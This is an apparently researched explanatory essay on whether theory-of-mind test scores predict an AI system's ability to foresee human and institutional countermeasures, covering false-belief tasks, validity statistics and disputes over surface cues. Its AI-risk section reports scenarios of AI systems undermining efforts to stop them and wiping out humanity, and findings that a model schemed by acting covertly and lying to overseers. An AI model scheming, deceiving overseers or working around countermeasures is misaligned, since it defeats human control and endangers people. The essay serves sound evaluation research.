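# Do theory-of-mind tests predict whether an AI system can anticipate human countermeasures?

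## What theory-of-mind tests ask, and what anticipating countermeasures requires

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Leslie (1994) credits the term to Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists later built tests of it for children, and in the 2020s researchers began giving the same tests, and many new ones, to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The leading models now perform about as well as humans on several of these tests, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), but researchers dispute what the scores mean.

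A countermeasure is an action that people or organisations take to block or reduce the effect of another's action, either in response to it or in expectation of it. For example, a shop might match a competitor's price cut, or it might expect the cut and tie its customers to a loyalty scheme beforehand. People who take countermeasures act on what they believe and want, so theory of mind seems useful for foreseeing them. Van Duijn and colleagues write that theory of mind supports forward planning because it lets people anticipate, before they act, how others will react. It is much less clear whether a high score on theory-of-mind tests shows that a system can use the ability in this way. No known study has compared models' test scores with their success at foreseeing how institutions respond, so the evidence has to come from related research.

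### How a false-belief task works

The best-known test is the false-belief task, in which a character holds a belief the reader knows to be wrong, and the reader must answer from the character's point of view. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes one version, which psychologists call the Sally–Anne task. Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is away, her sister Anne moves it under the couch. The tester then asks where the sandwich is, and where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

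To pass, a child must answer both that the sandwich is under the couch and that Sally will look for it on the table. A child who reports only what he himself knows will say that Sally will look under the couch, and fail. He has to notice that Sally was out of the room when the sandwich was moved, and keep what she believes separate from what he knows. Leslie puts the age at which children manage this at about four, though that is a rough mark. The 1983 study that introduced the task used a story about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves a bar of chocolate to another cupboard. According to van Duijn and colleagues, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where Maxi would look, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

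Language models get the task in writing, often in a version with a mislabelled container. A bag is full of popcorn, but the label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. A model passes if it predicts both that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate before she opens it and that she will see popcorn when she does. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes a set with 20 items of this kind and 20 in which an object moves while the character is away. It also explains that the model is asked more than one question because a solver could get the belief right without any theory of mind, by assuming that the character in such a story will be mistaken.

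The task is narrow by design. Only one character's belief matters, and the story contains every fact the reader needs and determines the right answer. The reader observes the situation without taking part in it, so Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, call this a third-person task. They caution that someone who does well on it will not necessarily show the same ability when dealing with another person directly.

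Hu and colleagues criticise researchers for equating passing the Sally–Anne task with being able to attribute a false belief, and equating that ability with having a theory of mind. They compare the mirror test, which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it reaches for its own head rather than the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would learn nothing about whether it recognises itself. Anyone who takes a false-belief score as a sign that a system can foresee countermeasures makes a further assumption on top of the two that Hu and colleagues criticise.

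A test's predictive validity is the degree to which its scores forecast a criterion, the real performance they should predict. Here the criterion is success at anticipating countermeasures. A test can measure the right thing and still have low predictive validity. An eye chart measures eyesight well, but an airline that ranked applicants by the chart alone would learn little about which of them will land a plane safely in a crosswind. Similarly, a false-belief task could measure false-belief attribution flawlessly and still be a poor predictor of who will foresee a competitor's next move.

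### The price cut

Suppose a supermarket chain plans to lower the price of its coffee, and Ruth sets prices at its closest rival. A theory-of-mind item about this situation might have the same structure as the sandwich story. In spring, a supplier told Ruth that the chain would leave its coffee prices alone. On Monday, the chain's board confidentially decides to cut them next month. The item asks whether Ruth knows of the plan and what price she expects to see next month. The correct answer is that she doesn't know and expects the old price.

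The chain's planners, by contrast, have to forecast what the rival, the suppliers and the competition authority will do over the next six months, and how that changes with the size of the price cut. After a 3% cut, perhaps nobody responds. After a 10% cut, the rival may well match the new price within weeks, leaving the chain with thinner margins and no new customers. A 30% cut may push the price below what the chain pays for the coffee. The rival could not match that for long and might complain to the authority instead, while the suppliers would worry that every other shop will demand cheaper coffee too. A larger cut can therefore change which opponents the chain faces as well as how strongly they respond.

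Ruth's ignorance is of some use in this forecast. It implies that the rival will not move before the cut becomes public, unless somebody leaks the plan. Beyond that, the forecast involves a good deal that the test item leaves out:

- There are several actors, and they watch one another. The authority may take an interest only because the rival complains, and the rival may complain only after the suppliers have refused to help it pay for a matching cut. A planner could judge each of them correctly in isolation and still get the sequence wrong.
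- Organisations have internal procedures. Ruth may want to match the price the same afternoon, but a change of that size may need the approval of a committee that meets once a month. What the rival finally does may be a compromise that no single person in the building wanted.
- Resources and legal powers limit what anyone can do about their beliefs. Ruth can be quite right that matching the cut would keep her customers and not have the cash for it. The authority can demand documents and impose fines, which no competitor can do, but it needs legal grounds. In many countries the law forbids a dominant firm to sell below cost in order to drive out its rivals, so a great deal turns on the chain's market share, and that is not a fact about anybody's mind.
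- The responses depend on the planner's own action. Nothing the reader answers about Sally changes what Sally does. The chain picks the size of the cut, and so it needs a whole set of conditional forecasts, that is, forecasts of what others will do if someone takes a stated action. Afterwards it can check only the forecast for the cut it actually made.
- Responses arrive late and at different speeds. The rival may react within days, the suppliers at the next round of contract talks, the authority after months of reading files. Quiet in the first weeks tells the planners rather little.
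- Some responses are new. The rival might launch an app that refunds the difference whenever the chain is cheaper, in a market where no shop has ever done so. The author of a test item knows the right answer before anyone sits the test. Here it may not be on anyone's list.

Hu and colleagues describe the basic human ability as a mapping from an observed action A to the mental states M that caused it (A → M). The Sally question also requires a step from belief to behaviour, but that step is easy because a person who wants her sandwich looks where she thinks it is. Most of the difficulty in predicting the rival is in this step. Ruth's beliefs about coffee prices don't determine what her company will do, because that also depends on her budget, her committee and the law.

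Another distinction that Hu and colleagues draw also matters in practice when responses are new. A model may give the same answers as people without using the same kind of computation, and a test of the answers alone cannot show whether it does. They give the example of a system that multiplies using a lookup table, which gives the right product for every pair of numbers in the table but cannot work out a pair outside it. How a forecasting system works would not matter to the chain's planners while the rival sticks to familiar moves, but it would matter a lot if the rival did something new, such as launching the app.

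### Why the question matters in the debate on AI risk

Some researchers worry that people could one day lose control of AI systems and be unable to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this would require systems that are capable enough, tend to use their capabilities harmfully, and are deployed where they can do damage. It lists theory of mind among the relevant capabilities, along with deception, persuasion and evading oversight, but notes that experts disagree about which combination or level would be enough.

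Much of the disagreement about this danger concerns countermeasures. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) disputed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI systems join forces and wipe out humanity with a biological weapon that spreads quietly. He argued that with enough real-time sequencing of viruses, such a weapon could hardly spread worldwide undetected, and that the same network would catch more sophisticated attacks that combine several pandemics with chemicals. He granted that governments today are slow and still rely on paper, but argued that a world about to build nanobots, as in the scenario, should also be quick to install defences.

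*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a power-seeking agent, unlike the damage from an ordinary technological accident, would try in sophisticated ways to undermine efforts to stop it. If such agents were capable enough, humans could lose their power permanently. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, makes a similar argument against Buterin, that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any that people can name in advance. It adds that in the scenario the defensive technology would come from AI systems, all allied with one another, which could fail to build it or build it badly.

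This dispute is partly about technology and who controls it, which no psychological test bears on, and partly about foresight. An attacker that overlooks the sequencing network gets caught by it instead of looking for a way around it or giving up the plan. Foresight alone may not be enough, since an attacker may know all about a defence and still have no means of beating it. But the worried side assumes that a capable system would anticipate much of what people and institutions do to stop it, so it is fair to ask how anyone could find out whether a given system can.

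The ability to anticipate countermeasures is hard to observe directly. Nobody can stage a takeover to see how well the plan allowed for human resistance, and even a price cut takes six months to play out and then shows the response to only one size of cut. A theory-of-mind test takes minutes, has an answer key, and allows comparison with decades of results from children and adults. The way theory of mind is defined also makes the tests a tempting substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the ability to "infer and predict people's beliefs, motives, and reasoning", which describes both what the question about Sally's sandwich tests and the foresight that the two sides are arguing about.

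Aoshima and Akiyama proposed theory-of-mind tests as part of safety evaluation and gave a series of reading tasks to openly available models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. In the hardest stories, one character hides an inconvenient truth, and the model has to take the view of the person being fooled. General language comprehension had improved across the models, but accuracy fell as the theory-of-mind tasks became harder. Aoshima and Akiyama concluded that none of the models could yet scheme, meaning act covertly against the people in charge and then lie about it. This conclusion assumes that a system that does badly on stories about deception is also bad at deceiving. That may be true, but the reading tasks cannot establish it. Apollo Research, whose work they describe, instead placed OpenAI's model o1 in situations where scheming was possible and found scheming in every aspect it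 tested. The results do not conflict, because the two studies tested different models, but only Apollo's method observes scheming directly.

The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI-commissioned evaluation that reported both strong advances on theory-of-mind tasks and the basic capabilities for simple scheming in one system. Finding the two together does not show that either predicts the other.

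Such inferences matter because companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations, as the 2026 edition of the report notes. It also warns that the validity of many benchmarks is hard to judge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly criticizes many evaluations for reporting performance numbers without linking them to the risk. Without that link, people might be alarmed by a high score from a system that would misjudge every regulator it faced, or reassured by a low score from a system that is poor at stories about Sally but has learned from court records and the business press a fair idea of what competition authorities usually do.

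## Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt one

Anyone who wants to foresee a countermeasure has to keep track of who knows what. A smuggler planning a new route needs to work out whether customs officers have heard of it and, if they have, whether they realize he knows this. False-belief tasks require the same kind of reasoning in a simpler form. A system that could not distinguish a character's belief from the facts would presumably also expect the officers to lie in wait on a road they have never heard of. On this view, the ability these tests are meant to measure is necessary for anticipating countermeasures, but far from sufficient.

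A more ambitious argument for a link is that the same mechanism could produce both the test answers and the predictions of countermeasures. On the classical account, which Hu and colleagues describe, people hold something like a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and they infer mental states by reasoning backwards from actions. A system with such a theory could also reason forwards, from what the customs service believes and wants to what it will do next. But there are rival accounts. Perhaps people infer mental states directly from visible features, such as annoyance from a frown. A language model that worked this way could do well on many test items without having a theory from which to predict actions.

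There is also a purely statistical reason to expect a link, which is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and the pattern is stronger in language models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. All 28 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82 (1 would be perfect). For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40–60% in typical sets of human tests. Part of this is because later models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over release dates. Haznitrama,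 Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the question because its 13 psychological tasks include a false-belief task and a test of recursive mindreading, which is working out what one person thinks another thinks. It tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of the tasks. The main component captured only 39% of the variance, so the tasks have less in common than ordinary benchmarks do. That component correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Much of what the scores share is therefore related to model size, and a theory-of-mind score would probably correlate with success at anticipating countermeasures even if the two had no specific connection.

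### When the opponent is an organisation

Many important countermeasures come from organisations, which are easy to talk about as if each had one mind. The political scientist Graham Allison criticised this habit in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He explained the same events with three models. The rational-actor model treats a government as a single person who has goals and picks the best way to reach them. The organisational-process model treats a government's actions as the output of large organisations following their routines. The governmental-politics model treats them as the result of bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal influence.

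The Soviets shipped the missiles in secret but left the sites without camouflage, and American spy planes photographed them. A single planner who wanted to surprise the Americans would be unlikely to do this. It makes more sense if the construction crews built the sites as they always had at home, where they hadn't needed to hide them. Kennedy's advisers were divided between an air strike and a naval blockade, and Allison explains the choice of the blockade partly by who argued for it and whom the president trusted.

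Treating a ministry like the single character in a false-belief question means adopting the rational-actor model. The organisational model mostly requires knowledge of routines, which a system might learn from manuals and official reports without any theory of mind. The politics model requires applying theory of mind to each of several officials. A forecaster who reads each of four officials correctly 90% of the time will read all four correctly only about 66% of the time, if the errors are independent.

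Even a perfect reading of everyone may not settle the outcome. Suppose three ministers have to answer a foreign tariff, and can retaliate, complain to the World Trade Organization, or wait. They rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade minister | Retaliate | Complain | Wait |
| Foreign minister | Complain | Wait | Retaliate |
| Finance minister | Wait | Retaliate | Complain |

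In pairwise votes, the three ministers choose retaliating over complaining, complaining over waiting, and waiting over retaliating, each by two votes to one. If the chair opens with retaliating against complaining, retaliating wins and then loses to waiting. If she opens with complaining against waiting, the government ends up retaliating, and if she opens with waiting against retaliating, it ends up complaining. A forecaster who knew exactly what each minister thought and wanted would still need to know the order of the votes. This weakens the case for a link but doesn't eliminate it, since knowing the order would be little help to a forecaster who misread the ministers.

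### When the opponent knows about the forecast

People change their behaviour when they realise that somebody is predicting it. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. An employer who notices that the employee shirks after every quiet day will start inspecting after quiet days. Once the employee notices the inspections, he will shirk on other days, and a forecast based on the old pattern will be wrong.

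Sometimes a correct forecast is useless. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had models play a bluffing game in which a player may overstate a hidden number and the opponent may challenge the claim. A challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation. If the probability of a bluff is p, a challenge brings 4p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is zero when p = 1/3. At the equilibrium they computed, players bluff one third of the time at every level of claim that an opponent might challenge, so an opponent who knows the exact proportion gains nothing from it. Airports search some passengers at random for a similar reason, since a smuggler who understands the policy still cannot tell whether the guards will open his bag.

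### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Reasoning further ahead is not always the best way to deal with a clever opponent. In the level-k model of strategic thinking, a level-k player chooses the best response to players who reason one step less. The standard example is the beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's remark about newspaper competitions in which readers try to pick the face that other readers will like best. Every player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

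Level-0 players choose without thinking about anyone else, and their average is about 50. A level-1 player expects this and says 33.3, which is two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects the others to be level-1 players and says 22.2, and a level-3 player says 14.8. A level-k player says 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. Everyone choosing 0 is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. If the highest guess were above 0, two-thirds of the average would be below it, and whoever made that guess could improve their chances by lowering it.

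In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version in four sessions, for a prize of about $13 a round. The average in the first round was 36.73, and the session averages ranged from 32.9 to 39.7. About a quarter of the players chose numbers near 22, no more than a tenth went three or more steps, and nobody chose 0.

The target was 24.5, two-thirds of 36.73. A player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have missed it by 24.5, only one point closer than a player who said 50 without thinking. The player at 0 reasons correctly from the false assumption that everyone else reasons as far as he does. The best guess is one step beyond the crowd, however far the crowd reasons, so deeper recursion doesn't necessarily produce better predictions.

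Nagel's players repeated the game for four rounds and saw the results after each. By the last round, the session averages had fallen to between 3.2 and 16.7. Nagel found no support for the idea that the players had learned to reason more deeply. In every later round, the most common choice was still about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, but the average they started from had fallen. Knowing what the players saw in the third round therefore helps more in predicting the fourth than being able to reason through ten levels.

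The recursive mindreading task that Hou and colleagues used has questions at up to seven levels. A model that scores high at the seventh level can follow a long chain of beliefs when a story spells it out, but it may still be unable to tell whether the people it faces will stop reasoning at the first or second level.

### What a correlation would show

These arguments conflict, and only data could show how strong the link is. Benchmark developers seldom collect such data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of it. Only 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer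 than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. As an example of a constructed task, the paper cites a theory-of-mind test in which models read invented conversations and are asked what the participants believe.

Suppose researchers scored a set of models on a theory-of-mind test (T) and on the criterion (C), success at anticipating countermeasures, and found a correlation of 0.64. This looks impressive. But suppose each score also correlates 0.8 with general capability (G). The partial correlation is the correlation between what remains of the two scores after one subtracts what general capability predicts:

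r(TC, holding G fixed) = (r_TC − r_TG × r_CG) / √[(1 − r_TG²)(1 − r_CG²)]

The numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0. If the test and the criterion correlated at 0.70 instead, the numerator would be 0.06, the denominator 0.36, and the partial correlation about 0.17.

If no correlation remains after controlling for general capability, the theory-of-mind test still predicts the criterion and might be good enough for a rough forecast. But so would any other test that correlates 0.8 with general capability, such as a test of chemistry or crossword clues. The score also couldn't distinguish between two equally capable models, only one of which foresees how a regulator will react. Kearns (2026) illustrates the general principle with mathematics in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate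 with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either correlates with a geography quiz (discriminant validity). Otherwise there's no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

Kearns also warns that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores often turn out to be stand-ins for model size. Controlling for size may not be enough, though, because size explained only about 25% of the variance in the general factor in a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac (2024), which Kearns summarises.

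The measure of general capability will contain error, so controlling for the measure removes only part of the shared capability and can distort the partial correlation. In the example where the true partial correlation is 0, if the capability measure correlates 0.9 with real capability, the correlations of 0.8 shrink to 0.72. The formula then gives a spurious partial correlation of about 0.25, which is larger than the 0.17 above.

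Researchers make the opposite error if they build the capability measure from the scores they want to compare. Krakauer removed the general component from five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he took as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. However, when five tests contribute about equally to a component, their remainders must sum to roughly zero, which alone pushes the average correlation towards −0.25. The average is therefore uninformative, though individual pairs may still be informative. A validation study should measure general capability with benchmarks that include neither the theory-of-mind test nor the criterion.

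Hou and colleagues ran the closest study to this so far, though they predicted scores on other psychological tasks. They sorted their 13 tasks into five groups, with false belief and recursive mindreading together as social reasoning, and predicted each task score from a general component of the other 12. Adding the scores of tasks in the same group as predictors reduced the error by 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. They caution that this does not make their groups equivalent to random ones, and because they tested the five groups jointly, the result doesn't show whether the social pair in particular helps. Still, psychological groupings added little even within one battery, which is some reason to doubt that a false-belief score would be especially useful for predicting how well a system foresees a competition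 authority's moves.

### Small samples, families and ceilings

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is consistent with almost no link or a very strong one. With the same number of models, a partial correlation of 0.17 would have an even wider interval, from about −0.31 to 0.58. Researchers would need roughly 280 independent models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true value of 0.17 from zero.

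Running the same models more often doesn't solve this. Sohail and colleagues collected games from 2,099 agents, but the agents came from only four model families. They used eight group averages (seven combinations of model and prompt, and the human players) to correlate how often players switched their choices with how much they earned. The correlation was 0.735, with an interval from 0.063 to 0.948.

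The 20 models may also amount to fewer than 20 independent observations, because models in the same family share training data, design and methods, and so tend to succeed and fail together. If the 20 models came from five families whose members all behaved alike, there would effectively be five observations, and the interval around 0.5 would run from about −0.68 to 0.96. Kearns adds that released models are not a random sample, because companies may publish only those that did well in internal testing, and that the population of models changes quickly. To account for similarity within families, Hou and colleagues resampled whole families when they computed intervals and made predictions only for families left out of the fitting.

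Ceiling effects are another problem. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models got all 14 main items of Hou and colleagues' false-belief task right, depending on how the items were presented, so the test cannot be used to rank those models. Suppose one model's true accuracy on such items is 97% and another's is 99%. If the items are independent, both will get all 14 right about 57% of the time, so most runs would show no difference between them. But the second model makes a third as many mistakes, which could matter a good deal over thousands of conversations.

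A ceiling on test scores also lowers correlations. If the test and the criterion correlate at 0.5 across a wide range of models, the expected correlation falls to about 0.14 among strong models whose test scores have only a quarter of the standard deviation. A weak correlation among the best models is therefore poor evidence that the ability doesn't matter, because the test may have been too easy for them.

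### A study of predictive validity

The hardest part of a proper study would be measuring how well models anticipate countermeasures. Researchers could collect a few hundred actions announced by firms and governments, such as takeover bids, tariffs and new rules on online platforms, before anyone has responded to them. For each action, the models would give probabilities for a list of responses over the next six months, including "no response" and "some other response". The researchers would score the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. The actions must be more recent than the models' training data, which might otherwise contain the answers. Because a forecast of no response will often be right, the score should measure improvement over a forecast based on how often such responses occurred in the past.

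Real cases show only the response to the action somebody actually took, so a staged exercise could complement them. Teams of people with budgets, procedures and conflicting interests would play the firms and agencies, and the researchers would vary the size of the action at random to check conditional forecasts for both large and small actions. Computer opponents with a set depth of reasoning, such as Sohail and colleagues used, would be cheaper and would show whether a model can find the right depth, but they would lack the committees and budgets that real organizations have.

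The study should cover as many model families as possible, with both weak and strong members, and count each model once. Hu and colleagues recommend open models that stay fixed, because a company may keep updating a closed model on the items it failed. The theory-of-mind test should contain new items in several formats, some hard enough that even the best models fail them. Each story also needs control questions of similar length and difficulty that involve no mental states, so that trouble with long texts isn't mistaken for poor theory of mind.

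Unreliable measurement of either ability would weaken the observed correlation between them. Suppose models' scores on two equally long sets of countermeasure forecasts correlate at only 0.5, and their scores on two versions of the theory-of-mind test correlate at 0.9. If the true correlation between the abilities were 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.34. More forecasting cases would make the forecast scores more reliable, which is a reason to collect hundreds of cases even if there are only a few dozen models.

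More mundane errors can also mislead, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun found. In the first version of their study, a 1,024-token limit on replies caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves that looked like strategic choices. After removing the invalid data, they could no longer estimate the correlation they had reported between different social abilities. They also found that changing the framing of the bluffing game left one model's rate of bluffing near 0.59 but raised another's from 0.08 to about 0.65. A validation study would have to record missing answers as missing and use several wordings for both the test and the criterion.

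Several controls would help to separate theory of mind from everything else that makes a model good:

- general capability, from benchmarks unrelated to either task, along with model size and release date;
- factual knowledge of the organisations in question, such as what a competition authority can legally do and how long it usually takes;
- forecasting skill on events that nobody decides, such as rainfall or the number of earthquakes in a month.

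Forecasting skill is probably the most informative of these controls. A model that is well calibrated and careful with base rates will predict both countermeasures and rainfall well, and predicting rainfall requires no theory of mind. The researchers would fit their prediction on some families, apply it to the rest, and check whether adding the theory-of-mind score to the controls reduces the error. They should also try other benchmarks in place of that score, because if a vocabulary quiz reduces the error just as much, the theory-of-mind test has no special predictive value.

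Even a careful study of this type could detect only a strong link. Hou and colleagues' 54 models belong to 23 families. With 23 independent observations and one control variable, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if its true value is about 0.57 or more. Researchers could avoid the shortage of families by experimenting on one model. They could train some copies on theory-of-mind tasks and others on control tasks of the same length, then compare the copies' forecasts of countermeasures. The copies would share their size, release date and nearly all their training. The extra training might only teach tricks for passing the test, so the researchers would also have to check the scores on formats not used in the training. If those scores rose but the forecasts did not improve, that would be fairly strong evidence against a link, at least for that model.

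## Story tests and the dispute over surface cues

Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether language models pass theory-of-mind tests by learning tricks of this kind. Much of the argument concerns surface cues, which are features of a test's wording or format that let a solver find the right answer without reasoning about mental states. In the usual stories about mislabelled containers, for example, the character believes the label, so a solver that only repeated the label would answer every question about her belief correctly and appear to understand her.

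### Kosinski's claim and the transparent bag

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to several language models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, roughly the level of children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version solved 70%, like six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 solved 90%, like seven-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text.

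One of Kosinski's tasks was the story of Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". He gave GPT-3.5 the story followed by an unfinished sentence and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. It assigned 99% to "chocolate" when the sentence was about what Sam believes is in the bag, and 100% to "popcorn" when the sentence was about what she sees on opening it.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to these stories that even children should be able to follow. In the best-known one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what she believes is in the bag. But when the story went on to say that Sam was delighted with her find and loved eating a certain food, the model preferred "popcorn" by 58%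 to 36%. These two completions are hard to reconcile, since someone who loves popcorn would have little reason to be delighted by a bag she believes is full of chocolate.

An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported "chocolate" for the second sentence as well, apparently because of an accidental double space in the middle of the story. The extra space was enough to raise "chocolate" to 53%.

GPT-3.5 made the same mistake about Sam's belief when she could not read (98% for "chocolate"), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and later both return. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave 99% to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. A solver that had learned only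 that people in such stories look in the wrong place would make this mistake.

Ullman uses a multiplication example to defend letting a few failures outweigh dozens of successes. A machine that gets 100 simple products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261 has an average above 99%, but it may only have memorised its answers.

Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink the tests they have given to children for decades. Ullman thinks we can avoid both conclusions by also considering how the test-taker probably reached the answer. We have good reasons to think that a child who passes has reasoned about Sally, but those reasons don't apply to a machine.

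### Tests on a larger scale

Ullman had tested one model on a handful of stories. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models on six sets of tasks. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioners' small involuntary movements.

Shapira and colleagues built one of the six sets from Kosinski's stories, adding versions in which the label is correct and up to four of Ullman's alterations for each story, for a total of 183 questions. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and they concluded that the models had some theory-of-mind ability but relied on shallow heuristics.

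Results on the other sets varied widely. One model reached 96% on scenes in which triangles and circles chase and startle each other. On stories about faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it, none of the 15 models beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4's score on questions about social common sense depended on the format, at 79% when it picked an option directly and 72% when it reasoned step by step first. Scores also tended to be highest on the oldest datasets. Shapira and colleagues point out that researchers write harder tests as models improve, but old tests have also had more time to enter training data.

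They noted that Kosinski's original stories contained only false beliefs, so a solver could do well by assuming that the character is always mistaken. The published version of his paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), prevents this by adding three controls to each false-belief story in which the character is right, and a reversed version of all four. To solve a task, a model has to answer 16 prompts correctly across these eight stories.

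Older models solved no tasks under this rule, the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. A model that answered each prompt correctly 90% of the time would get all 16 right in only about 19% of tasks if its errors were independent (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19), so GPT-3.5 may have answered most prompts correctly. According to a news summary, *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*, GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks with mislabelled containers but only 60% of those in which somebody moves an object.

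### People and models on the same tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with people. Their experiments had 1,907 human participants in total. The tests covered false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas, and "strange stories" involving situations such as misdirection. Each model took every test 15 times in separate chats. Both people and models scored at or near the maximum on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people on hints, irony and the strange stories, while the largest LLaMA2 model did worse than people on all three.

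The order was reversed on the faux pas test, where GPT-4 scored well below people and LLaMA2 got everything right in all but one run. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer to this type of question is always no.

In nearly all of their errors, the GPT models said that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 was biased towards saying that characters don't know things, which earns full marks on a test where "no" is always correct. The original faux pas scores therefore understated what GPT-4 could infer and overstated what LLaMA2 could, so anyone using them to choose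 a model would have picked the wrong one.

IEEE Spectrum reported that Strachan and colleagues did not claim the models actually have theory of mind. One worry was contamination, since a model may have seen the tests, or discussions of them, in its training data. Because most of the tests came from published articles, the team also wrote new items with the same logic but different content. Scores on the new false-belief items were still nearly perfect. On the other tests, only GPT-3.5's faux pas score was clearly worse on the new items, and it was already poor on the original ones.

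Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report the criticism that contamination inflated these results. They point to a test that other researchers wrote from scratch in 2024, on which GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. That gap could also mean that the new test was harder for reasons unrelated to contamination. Newly written items don't settle the matter if they reuse an old structure, because a model can learn the structure. For example, Shapira and colleagues compare a story about a beer bottle labelled "wine" with one about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files", and the two match almost phrase by phrase.

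Strachan and colleagues also tested the GPT models on altered stories like Ullman's, and the models again did badly. They then gave the alterations to 757 people, who failed on half of them. This weakens the claim that such failures prove a system lacks theory of mind, since the same argument would apply to many of the participants. People may also fall back on a known script when a story looks familiar, or not stop to think about what someone can see in a glass box.

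### Where the reasoning breaks down

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which models go wrong. They used the transparent-container stories, on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had each been right only 18.8% of the time in Shapira and colleagues' tests. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label, and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

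To answer correctly, the reader has to infer that Anna can see into the transparent container, that she does look, and that she recognises the ice cream. Pi and colleagues stated one of these inferences explicitly at a time and checked whether the answers improved. They ran each wording 20 times on each of 14 stories. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
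|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
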